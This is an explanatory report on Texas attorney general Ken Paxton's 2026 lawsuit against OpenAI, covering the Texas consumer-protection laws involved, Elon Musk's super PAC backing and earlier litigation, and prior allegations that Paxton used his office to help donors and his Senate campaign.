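# Ken Paxton's lawsuit against OpenAI, his 2026 Senate campaign and Elon Musk's backing

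## Ken Paxton, Elon Musk and Sam Altman before the lawsuit

On October 23, 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of deceiving and harming Texans with the chatbot ChatGPT. Paxton was also the Republican candidate in a US Senate election eleven days away. The largest donor behind his candidacy was Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company and had lost his own lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman in May. Because of these connections, press coverage discussed the suit alongside Musk's interests from the first day.

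### The people involved

As attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton is the state's elected chief lawyer and can sue companies in its name. The Texas Tribune counted at least two dozen lawsuits he had filed against large technology companies in five years. In May 2026, he beat the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in a runoff for the Republican nomination. The Democratic nominee was James Talarico, a state representative from Austin. The race was close when Paxton sued OpenAI, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

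Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and runs it. The company's board fired him in 2023 and reinstated him within days. By May 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and was moving toward an initial public offering, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk, the world's richest person, also co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he started xAI, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT. He put nearly $200 million behind Paxton's candidacy, according to *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), The Gilmer Mirror's reprint of a later version of the Texas Tribune's story on the suit.

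### What a Texas attorney general can do alone

Paxton's main legal tool is the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. The Texas Legislature passed it in 1973 and with it set up a Consumer Protection Division in the attorney general's office (Fincher and Davis, 2016). The act, in chapter 17 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, outlaws "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade and gives 34 examples. Some are very specific, such as winding back an odometer. Others, such as claiming that a service has characteristics or benefits it lacks, or hiding known information to draw a customer into a deal, could apply to almost any business.

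The attorney general's office can investigate a company before going to court. It can serve the company with a civil investigative demand, which is an order to hand over documents. It can also require written statements and question people under oath. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel a demand for documents, but otherwise it must comply. Anyone who destroys or hides documents to avoid complying commits a misdemeanor.

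The office also doesn't need anyone's permission to sue. Under the statute, the division must have "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the act, has broken it or is about to, and must believe that a suit would be in the public interest. The division makes both judgments itself. It must normally contact the target at least seven days before filing and describe the alleged conduct in general terms, though it may skip this step if it fears an emergency, evasion or the destruction of records. If the seven-day rule applied here, the office contacted OpenAI by October 16.

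Only a court can order remedies. A judge may issue an injunction, an order that requires or forbids conduct, and the state does not have to post the bond that normally protects a defendant against a mistaken order. The judge or jury may also award the state a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, and up to $250,000 more if the conduct aimed to take money or property from consumers aged 65 or older. The court can also order compensation for identifiable victims. For a product with millions of users, the total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations, since 100,000 of them at the maximum rate would come to $1 billion. Such cases tend to settle before a court calculates the penalty, according to *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026). Texas settled with Meta for $1.4 billion in 2024 and with Google for $1.375 billion in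 2025, on claims that also involved the companies' handling of biometric data.

A private consumer who sues under the same act must point to one of the listed practices, show that he or she relied on the deception, and show a resulting loss. The attorney general can rely on the general ban, and Texas argues that it need not allege any injury when it seeks penalties. Bracewell and Syed write that the state builds cases on old and obscure statements. Its petition against the gaming platform Roblox (a petition is the document that opens a lawsuit in a Texas state court) drew on a 2009 blog post and a 2013 magazine interview. Their law firm defended Google against Texas, so they write from the defendants' side, but the wording of the statute is clearly as broad as they complain it is.

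The DTPA mostly excludes claims for bodily injury, death or mental anguish, so a state case over a harmful product such as a chatbot has to rest largely on what the company told the public about it. If a consumer sues in bad faith or to harass, the court must make that consumer pay the defendant's legal fees, but the section under which the attorney general sues has no such clause. A defendant who suspects a political motive would therefore find little help in the DTPA, because the test is whether the defendant deceived people, regardless of why the official sued.

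Several companies have also successfully challenged whether Paxton's office could sue them in Texas, or in the county it chose. In January 2025 a Texas appeals court held that misleading statements which Google's employees had directed from outside the state were not enough to give Texas courts jurisdiction. TikTok got its cases moved from Galveston County to Travis County, which contains Austin, after arguing that merely having users in a county did not amount to doing business there. OpenAI could make both arguments, since it is a California company and Paxton sued it in Collin County, north of Dallas.

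The second relevant law is the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which the Legislature passed in 2023 and which took effect in September 2024. Under chapter 509 of the same *Business and Commerce Code*, an online service must have users register their age before they open an account. Unless a verified parent allows it, the service may not sell or share the personal data of a user it knows to be under 18, show that user targeted advertising, collect the user's precise location or let the user buy things. It must also give parents tools to supervise the account. A violation counts as a deceptive practice under the DTPA and carries the same penalties, but only the attorney general can bring a DTPA case over it. Parents can sue for an injunction or a declaration, but not for money.

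How far the SCOPE Act applies to chatbots is debatable. Apart from services that carry a large share of sexual material, it covers only services that let users interact socially with one another, create a profile, and post content that other users can see. It also exempts services that mainly give access to content the provider generates or selects, if any chat between users is incidental. Because someone typing questions into ChatGPT is talking to a program, OpenAI could argue from either provision that the act does not apply. Texas would have to respond by pointing to features that let users share material with each other.

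In July 2026, three months before the suit, the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, also kept in place a preliminary injunction against part of the SCOPE Act. That part requires services to filter out material that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and several other harms before minors can see it. Judge Dana Douglas wrote for the court in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026) that the requirement conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. The same ruling lifted the lower court's blocks on the act's advertising rules and on age checks for sexual material. In October, Paxton could therefore use most of the act, but not the filtering requirement, which was the part closest to the complaint that a chatbot had talked to teenagers about suicide.

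### A candidate's campaign and a super PAC

Musk could not have given $200 million to Paxton's own campaign, because an individual may give a candidate only $3,500 per election in the 2025–2026 cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, for a total of $7,000, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The candidate's committee spends that money as the candidate wishes.

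A super PAC is a separate political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence an election. It can buy advertising and pay for other efforts of its own to get a candidate elected, but it cannot give the money away. *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, says that super PACs "cannot make contributions." The system grew out of two 2010 court decisions, *Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the sums may be unlimited as long as the committee does not coordinate its spending with the campaign. If a committee plans an advertisement with the candidate, the law generally treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

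These rules prevent a candidate from controlling a super PAC's money, but the candidate can still find out who gave it, because super PACs report their donors to the FEC and the reports are public. A very large gift to a super PAC is lawful and is not by itself evidence of a bargain, though it does give the candidate an obvious reason to be grateful. Little else about Paxton and Musk can be inferred from the campaign finance rules.

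### Musk and OpenAI, from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, now its president, were among the founders, and Musk gave about $38 million in the early years. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. Altman later testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. He also testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly to prevent any one person from controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI better than humans. Musk says that Altman and Brockman turned the charity into a money-making business behind his back.

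Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. OpenAI had added a for-profit arm by the time Microsoft began investing in it in 2019. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became the world's best-known AI product. Musk founded xAI the following year and released Grok. He has since been both a competitor of OpenAI and an aggrieved founder, and the two roles are hard to separate in his actions toward the company.

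Musk sued in early 2024 and refiled the case in federal court in California some months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by using money given for a charitable purpose for something else. He accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable side rather than to himself. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the company's for-profit structure, and either order would have badly disrupted xAI's largest rival. OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the trial that the suit was a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reported. The accusation that suing OpenAI served Musk's business was therefore well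 established before Paxton filed his own suit.

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. Musk testified over three days and told the jurors the case was simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The defense argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk had known of the plans, and that he sued because he could not have the company to himself.

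The jury never reached those questions. On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, its nine members unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years, and the jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision formally belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

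Some later accounts of this defeat are wrong or incomplete. The Texas Tribune's story, as it appears in The Gilmer Mirror, says Musk sued for $1.5 billion and a federal judge threw the case out. Trial coverage gives a sum roughly a hundred times larger, $150 billion in Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) and $134 billion in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so the Tribune's figure looks like a slip. A judge did dismiss the case, but the story leaves out the jury and the reason for the dismissal. Readers could conclude that a court had found no merit in Musk's complaint, when no court had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

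On the day of the verdict, Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported in *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. He called the decision a "calendar technicality." His lawyer, Steven Molo, also told the Daily Journal, in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, that there had been no finding on the charitable trust and that the evidence for it was strong. One obstacle to the appeal is that appeals courts are reluctant to disturb a jury's findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of the plans. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

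Musk also fought OpenAI in two other cases. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that in June a federal judge in California dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets through former xAI employees, and did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again. In the other case, over Apple's App Store, Musk moved in September to drop his claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI, according to AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026). Five weeks before Texas sued, Musk had lost to OpenAI twice that year and was still suing it.

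### What Musk could gain from restrictions in Texas

*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported on the day of the filing that Paxton had asked for an injunction that would make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for each new model. A competitor might profit from both measures. Teenagers in Texas who lost ChatGPT could turn to another chatbot and might stay with it as adults. Waiting for approval would slow OpenAI's releases in a business where companies replace their models every few months.

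The effect might also extend beyond Texas. Joanna Forster, a lawyer who advises large technology companies, told The Texas Tribune that companies facing different rules in different states can run separate versions of a product, leave some states, or apply the strictest state's standard everywhere. If OpenAI chose the last option, a Texas court's order would in effect set its release schedule for the whole country. Such an order could also hurt the company's planned share sale.

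This is speculation about what would follow if Texas won, and it depends on several uncertain steps. Paxton had asked for the injunction but had not yet won it. If a court granted it, OpenAI's loss of users and time would benefit Google, Anthropic and every other chatbot maker, as well as xAI, and nothing suggests that Grok would gain the largest share.

A victory against OpenAI could also hurt Musk. If calling an unsafe chatbot safe breaks Texas law, the attorney general could bring the same case against xAI. Grok would be an easy target because it has drawn criticism for letting users make fake pornographic images of real people, including children. California's attorney general opened an investigation into that, but Klibanoff noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk. His commercial advantage from the suit depends heavily on Texas continuing to treat the two companies differently,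 because restrictions on every chatbot would burden xAI about as much as OpenAI.

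## Earlier accusations that Paxton used his office to help donors and allies

Before he sued OpenAI, Paxton had faced an impeachment trial over favors to a campaign donor and a federal case over his investigation of a group that had criticized Musk. In January 2026, Texas Democrats also accused him of sparing Musk's chatbot, Grok. These episodes could support a suspicion that he sued OpenAI for Musk's benefit, though some are much better evidence than others.

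### The donor and the foreclosure opinion

The Republican-led Texas House impeached Paxton on May 27, 2023, by 121 votes to 23. Several of the 20 charges concerned Nate Paul, an Austin real estate investor whom The Texas Tribune (2023) described as Paxton's friend and political donor.

The second charge was about legal opinions. A Texas attorney general can publish a written opinion on what the law means, though courts do not have to follow it. The attorney general normally writes one only when a public body or official asks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Paxton Uses Force of AG's Office to Counter Cornyn Money Edge* (2026). The Texas House of Representatives' *Articles of Impeachment* accused Paxton of having his staff prepare an opinion to prevent foreclosure sales of properties owned by Paul or his businesses. Paxton allegedly hid his role by getting a state senator, Bryan Hughes,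 to request the opinion, and allegedly told his staff to reverse their legal conclusion to help Paul.

Other articles alleged that, in return, Paul employed a woman with whom Paxton was having an affair and provided renovations to Paxton's home. The House called both bribery. Another article accused Paxton of firing employees who had reported him to law enforcement.

Paxton said the charges rested on "hearsay and gossip, parroting long-disproven claims," PBS reported. The state Senate acquitted him in September 2023 on all 16 articles it tried, NBC Bay Area's *Acquitted* reported, and he returned to office. Tony Buzbee, who defended him, later became one of the private lawyers representing Texas against OpenAI.

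Because Paxton was acquitted, the foreclosure favor remains an allegation. It also differs from what critics suspect in the OpenAI case. The House alleged that Paxton received specific personal benefits, and people in his office had reported him. Musk's money went to efforts to elect Paxton, which is lawful, and no one in the office has publicly made a similar accusation about the OpenAI suit.

### Media Matters and X's advertisers

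On November 16, 2023, Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit in Washington that monitors conservative media, published an article by Eric Hananoki that showed advertisements for Apple, IBM and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Musk's social network. Hananoki also wrote that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several large companies paused advertising on X. On November 18, Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit" against Media Matters. The next day Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, posted that fraud is both a civil and criminal violation and that there are numerous conservative state attorneys general. Musk replied that this was interesting.

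X sued Media Matters in a Texas federal court on November 20, accusing it of manipulating the platform to produce the pairings it had reported. That evening, Paxton announced that he was investigating Media Matters for possible fraud, according to The Texas Tribune (2023). His press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Opens Investigation into Media Matters* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2023), cited the DTPA, repeated the allegation of manipulated data, and called Media Matters "a radical anti-free speech organization." Media Matters noted that two of Paxton's former deputies, Judd Stone and Chris Hilton, lead the law firm representing X in the suit.

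After the announcement, Paxton's office issued a civil investigative demand for Media Matters' communications about Musk's purchase of X, its contacts with advertisers and the sources of funding for its reporting on X. The date is uncertain. Media Matters (2024) wrote in its complaint that Paxton issued the demand the day after his announcement, but the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Texas attorney general subpoenas Media Matters after report on X* gives December 1, perhaps because the demand arrived then.

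Paxton said he had started the investigation after hearing of X's suit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opens investigation into Media Matters*. In interviews, he said Media Matters might be liable under Texas law if X's allegation proved true.

Media Matters sued Paxton in Maryland in December 2023 and refiled the case in Washington in January 2024, arguing that he was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its reporting. On April 12, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta issued a preliminary injunction that stopped Paxton from enforcing the demand while the case continued. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the injunction in *Media Matters v. Paxton* on May 30, 2025.

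To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that its speech was protected, that Paxton's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the response. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for the appeals court, cited three pieces of evidence about motive. Paxton's press release showed that he had opened the investigation in response to the reporting, he had described Media Matters in political terms, and he had urged other attorneys general to investigate it. Edwards also found no evidence for Paxton's argument that the reporters had set out to mislead consumers about X.

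This finding carries less weight than it would after a full contest, because both courts ruled at an early stage, on whether Media Matters was likely to win, and because Paxton's lawyers never disputed that the investigation was retaliatory. They argued instead that courts in Washington had no power over him, and that Media Matters could not sue before he had asked a Texas court to enforce the demand. Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result on a narrower ground. In her view, Media Matters had caused most of the harm itself by cutting back its reporting, but it could sue because other groups were reconsidering whether to work with it.

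Angelo Carusone, the president of Media Matters, said that Musk had encouraged Republican attorneys general to harass critics and that Paxton "took up the call." Neither court found that Paxton had acted at Musk's request or for his benefit.

Paxton could have investigated Media Matters for political reasons rather than as a favor to Musk. Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, also investigated the group and went to court to enforce his own demand for documents. Paxton had served a similar demand on X itself before Musk bought it, when it was still called Twitter and had just banned Trump. And in November 2023 Paxton was not yet running for the Senate. He entered the race in April 2025.

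The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker last listed the case against Paxton as ongoing, and the injunction lasts until the court decides it. In X's separate suit against Media Matters, a Texas federal judge ordered the organization in April 2026 to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). X may therefore obtain some of the kinds of material that Paxton could not.

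OpenAI could use the Media Matters rulings to raise the question of Paxton's motive, which the DTPA leaves out. The protection can also extend to lawsuits he has already filed. In June 2026 another federal judge blocked his state suit against ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform, which welcomed the decision as a First Amendment victory, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Federal judge blocks Paxton's lawsuit against Democratic fundraising platform*. But OpenAI would have to show that Paxton sued because of something it had said. Suing to please a donor would be improper for other reasons, but it would not be retaliation for speech.

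Paxton also investigated the advertising industry. On November 21, 2024, his office demanded documents from the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group. It suspected the group of organizing an advertising boycott of social networks that fell short of its members' "brand safety" standards, rules about what content may appear near an ad. Such a boycott could violate Texas antitrust law, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Opens Investigation Into Possible Conspiracy by Advertising Companies* (2024). The announcement did not mention X, but X had sued the federation over the same alleged boycott in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paxton investigates ad network Musk sued over X boycott*. A federation spokesperson told MediaPost, for *Texas AG Investigates WFA Over Ad 'Boycott'*, that its brand safety initiative, which had since shut down,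 was "voluntary and pro-competitive."

In April 2026 Texas joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven other states in an antitrust case against three large advertising agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The FTC accused them of working through trade associations since 2018 to impose common standards against "misinformation" across the industry. The agencies settled immediately. A federal judge approved orders that forbid them to agree on common brand safety standards or to restrict advertising on politically motivated criteria, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. The orders do not cover the federation, and because the agencies agreed to them, no court tested the allegations. Since the FTC and seven other states sued on a similar theory, Musk is not needed to explain Paxton's interest in it. Republicans led the FTC and all eight attorney general's offices, and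 their shared politics may be enough to explain it.

Paxton acted against both Media Matters and the advertisers after X had sued them, and he pursued much the same allegation. The OpenAI suit only partly fits that pattern. Paxton filed it five months after Musk lost to OpenAI at trial, but on different grounds. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying a charity, while Texas accused it of deceiving and harming its chatbot's users.

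### Grok in Texas and California

In early January 2026, X users were asking Grok to "undress" people in photographs, and it produced sexualized images of women and children without their consent. *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single day. X limited image requests to paying subscribers, and Musk said people who used Grok to make illegal content would face "consequences."

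On January 12, 43 Democrats in the Texas House asked Paxton to investigate Elon Musk's AI chatbot. Mihaela Plesa, the Dallas representative who led them, said he had the power to act but lacked "the willingness to apply this law to a Republican mega-donor," as Texas Public Radio reported in *Texas House Democrats call for investigation into Elon Musk's AI chatbot* (2026). The Democrats were Paxton's political opponents in an election year, so their view of his motives is not independent evidence. But his office offered no other explanation. It did not respond to Texas Public Radio or The Dallas Morning News, as Jankowski noted in *Texas Democrats call on AG Ken Paxton to investigate Elon Musk's AI*.

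California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of xAI on January 14, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later, he demanded that the company immediately stop creating and distributing the images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). AB 621, a California law that had taken effect two weeks earlier, created liability for making and distributing deepfake pornography (realistic fake sexual images of real people). Sam Dordulian, a former sex crimes prosecutor, told The Markup (2026) that X and xAI appeared to be violating it. Arizona's attorney general also opened an investigation, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*.

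Republican officials also criticized xAI. In late January, 35 attorneys general wrote to the company, demanding that it make Grok unable to produce such images, remove the existing ones and act against the users who had made them. *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), from the Michigan Attorney General's Office, lists the Republican attorneys general of Idaho, Kentucky and Utah among the signers. Paxton did not sign, but neither did the attorneys general of 18 other states, including California, so little can be inferred from his absence alone.

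Texas law may not have given Paxton as strong a case as Plesa suggested. The Democrats relied partly on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and which the attorney general enforces. It bans developing or deploying AI "with the sole intent" of producing child pornography or certain unlawful deepfakes, according to Hoodline (2026). Grok also answers questions and writes text, so xAI could easily argue that producing such material was not its sole intent.

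Two other Texas laws also fit poorly. Senate Bill 20, in force since September 2025, makes it a crime to use AI to create child pornography, which applies most directly to the user who requests an image. House Bill 1181 requires age checks on websites where at least a third of the content is sexually explicit, and Paxton would have had to show that X met that threshold.

The consumer protection laws that Paxton later used against OpenAI looked more promising. His office had already said, when it announced investigations into Character.AI and other companies, that the SCOPE Act's protections extend to minors' use of AI products. The act fits Grok on X better than it fits ChatGPT, because people on X have profiles and post for one another, but its privacy and parental control rules do not directly address deepfakes. Under the DTPA, Paxton would have needed to identify something deceptive. That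 could be difficult where xAI had openly advertised how permissive Grok was, as the 35 attorneys general complained, but he could have tested X's public promises about removing illegal images.

When Paxton sued OpenAI in October, Texas had still taken no action against Musk over Grok, according to Klibanoff. On November 23, two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualized deepfakes, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026) identifies them as Jay Jones of Virginia and Dan Rayfield of Oregon. Both sued under their states' consumer protection laws and accused the companies of removing safeguards from Grok, according to Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026).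 No court has ruled on whether those laws cover Grok's images.

The contrast between Grok and ChatGPT is the best evidence of favoritism in this history. Paxton sued OpenAI over harm to children but took no public action against Grok, which belonged to Musk, his largest backer, after it caused widely publicized harm to children. He may have had an innocent reason, such as doubts about the law or an unannounced investigation, but he gave none in January. Musk's spending on the Senate race does not fully explain the contrast, because it began months after Paxton declined to act publicly on Grok. Even if Paxton was deliberately lenient toward Musk, he might have sued OpenAI anyway, as he had sued other technology companies in which Musk had no stake.

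## Paxton's technology lawsuits and his campaign for the Republican nomination

Between April 2025, when Paxton entered the Senate race, and May 2026, when he won the Republican nomination, he sued at least 15 technology companies and online retailers, nine of them within the three weeks before a vote. Musk was not yet one of his known major donors. So suing OpenAI eleven days before an election would have been in character for Paxton even if Musk had never given him anything.

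### The primary against John Cornyn

Cornyn first won his Senate seat in 2002 and had never lost an election. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Republican leaders in Washington supported him because they feared that Paxton's scandals would turn a safe seat into an expensive contest.

Cornyn also had far more money. By early May his campaign committees had raised $26.5 million to Paxton's $8.1 million. The largest super PAC on Cornyn's side had raised $35.6 million, while the main one supporting Paxton had raised $8.2 million, according to The Texas Tribune. Paxton was used to state elections, in which Texas sets no limit on contributions, and he struggled to raise money under the federal limits. Cornyn's side outspent Paxton's by almost nine to one. The Tribune did not list Musk among the large donors on Paxton's side, but one group that gave $950,000, Preserve Texas Inc., does not disclose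 its donors.

In the primary on March 3, Cornyn took 42% of the vote, Paxton 40.5% and Representative Wesley Hunt 13.5%. Nobody had a majority, so Cornyn and Paxton advanced to a runoff on May 26. President Trump promised the day after the primary to endorse one of them soon, but waited until May 19 to choose Paxton, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Paxton won the runoff with 63.8% of more than 1.38 million votes, according to Schneider's *Ken Paxton cruises to big win against incumbent Sen. John Cornyn* (2026). Trump's endorsement probably widened the margin, but Paxton already led by about seven points in polls from the first half of May, according to Brookings' *Paxton’s landslide win signals end of Bush-era Texas GOP* (2026).

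### Press releases and legal opinions

Paxton did little conventional campaigning for most of the primary. He did not headline a campaign rally until February 16, 2026, ten months after he announced and one day before early voting began. Until that month, the only television advertisement on his behalf was one attacking Hunt, which cost $674,000 to air. Beaumont (2026) reports in *Texas Republican Ken Paxton is stepping up his Senate bid against Cornyn* that he drew attention mainly through his actions as attorney general. In October 2025, for example, Paxton sued the companies behind Tylenol a few weeks after Trump told pregnant women not to take it.

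Bloomberg Government reported on March 2, the day before the primary, that Paxton's office had put out almost two press releases a day in February. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist at the University of Houston, said that Paxton didn't need to raise much money because he could get attention through his office. The office rarely answers reporters' questions, and it did not respond to a question about its part in raising Paxton's political profile.

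Paxton's publicity clearly rose before the March vote, but the evidence for a similar rise in April is weak. The Texas Observer (2026) read nearly 300 releases that his office issued from April 2025 through April 2026. It counted 34 in February, or 1.7 for each weekday, which fits Bloomberg Government's figure. The only busier month was August 2025, with 37, when Democrats in the Texas House stayed away for two weeks to block a vote on new congressional districts. The Observer also pointed out that the office issued 23 releases in April 2026, ahead of the runoff, compared with 16 a year earlier, but 23 was about the monthly average for the whole period.

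In early 2026, Paxton reversed two legal opinions that Cornyn had written as attorney general, a post Cornyn held from 1999 to 2002. On January 19, Martin Luther King Jr. Day, Paxton replaced a 1999 opinion on race and diversity with a 74-page opinion in which he found diversity programs in Texas government broadly unconstitutional. On February 10, a week before early voting, he withdrew a 2001 opinion that had allowed undocumented migrants to get occupational licenses. In his press release, he named his opponent: "I have rescinded John Cornyn's legal opinion that put Texans last."

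No official or public body had asked for either opinion. Bloomberg Government obtained records showing that Paxton had issued no other unrequested opinion since he took office in 2015. Robert Heath, who ran the opinion committee under two earlier attorneys general, said he had never seen another attorney general issue an opinion without a request.

Matt Mackowiak, a senior adviser to Cornyn's campaign, said Paxton "sees no limits on political use of his taxpayer-funded office." Mackowiak's job was to help defeat Paxton, but the records support part of his complaint. In more than a decade, Paxton had departed from the normal procedure twice, both times within seven weeks of a primary and against his opponent. The timing and target are hard to explain without the campaign.

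Texas law forbids the use of public resources for political advertising, and Paxton has enforced that ban against school districts. Andrew Cates, a government ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government it was unclear whether Paxton had misused his office. He called the opinions "suspect, dicey," and found it interesting that they targeted Paxton's opponent. Paxton did not have to give up his office to run, because the Texas law that makes some officials resign before seeking another post applies mostly to local ones.

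Many Republican voters may have liked this use of the office. KEDT (2026) reported that State Senator Mayes Middleton, the front-runner in the Republican runoff to succeed Paxton as attorney general, promised to use "every resource and tool" to back Trump.

### A record that began before the campaign

Lawsuits are harder to judge than the two opinions because a suit can help a candidate and still have a good legal basis. Paxton had also been pursuing technology companies for some time before he ran for the Senate.

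In June 2024 Paxton set up a team to enforce privacy law against technology and AI companies. The next month Meta agreed to its $1.4 billion settlement over a facial recognition program it had already shut down. The settlement was the largest of its kind won by a single state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). In September 2024 Paxton settled with a company that sold generative AI for healthcare, which he had accused of making false and misleading statements about its products. He later made a similar accusation against OpenAI. He sued TikTok in October 2024 and again in January 2025, the second time for allegedly deceiving the public about whether the app was safe for minors.

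In December 2024, Paxton opened investigations into 15 technology and AI companies, including Discord, Instagram, Reddit and the chatbot company Character.AI, over their safety and privacy practices for minors. This was four months before he became a Senate candidate and almost two years before he sued OpenAI.

The Google settlement, over tracking users' data without permission, followed in October 2025, during the primary. The money from both settlements goes to the state treasury, The Texas Tribune reported. In the fall of 2026, the Tribune reported that Meta would pay Texas another $1 billion. Sums of this size suggest that the companies took Paxton's claims seriously, although large companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the risk and expense of a trial.

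A bipartisan group of attorneys general led by California and New York also sued TikTok, and more than 30 states sued Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state's attorney general brought under a consumer protection law. Meta and TikTok compete with X for users and advertising, so Musk could have gained a little from Paxton's suits against them, but Democrats with no reason to help Musk brought much the same cases.

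Paxton also used lawsuits in his campaigns before the Senate race. His office sued the Biden administration more than 100 times in four years, and Texas led almost four times as many such suits as any other state. He cited the suits in his 2022 reelection campaign, when opponents were attacking him over securities fraud charges, according to The Texas Tribune. In 2026, during the contest with Cornyn, he told a conservative group in Little Elm, north of Dallas, that he had sued Biden 107 times and won 80% of the cases, according to CBS News' *Paxton leans into "fighter" message in Texas Senate seat*. The Tribune's analysis put the success rate at about two-thirds, by the most generous measure.

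Aaron Reitz, then one of Paxton's deputies, said in 2021 that the office filed "minimally viable lawsuits" against the Biden administration and refined them later. At least one of Paxton's technology suits may also have been hasty. On December 15, 2025, he sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL, alleging that their televisions recorded what people watched without their consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton’s Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025) reported that four days later, judges in two counties refused his requests for emergency orders against LG and TCL. Texas dropped its case against LG on December 23, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Defeats Texas TV Spying Claims After Paxton Withdraws* (2025), but kept its claims against the other four companies.

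### How close the suits came to the votes

On February 17, 2026, the first day of early voting, Paxton sued the wireless router maker TP-Link and said he would sue several more companies with links to China that week. He accused TP-Link of labeling its routers as made in Vietnam when nearly all the parts came from China, and of leaving users open to Chinese hackers, according to *TP-Link Sued by Texas in First of Several China Spying Suits* (Autullo, 2026).

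The next day he sued Anzu Robotics, a drone maker that relied on software from the Chinese company DJI, according to NTD's *Texas Sues Drone Maker Anzu Over Alleged Ties to CCP*. In his petition, he called one of Anzu's drones a DJI model "painted green," according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Files Four Major Lawsuits Against CCP-Linked Companies*. On February 19 he sued Lorex for failing to disclose that the Chinese company Dahua made its security cameras, according to MLex's *Texas sues Lorex Technology for failing to disclose camera manufacturer* (2026). The same day he accused the shopping app Temu of secretly taking customers' data, according to Konnath's *Texas AG Launches Latest Suit Over Temu Data, China Ties* (2026). On February 20 he filed the fifth suit, against the clothing retailer Shein, which told DLA Piper (2026) that it strongly disagreed with the allegations and would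 prove its position in court.

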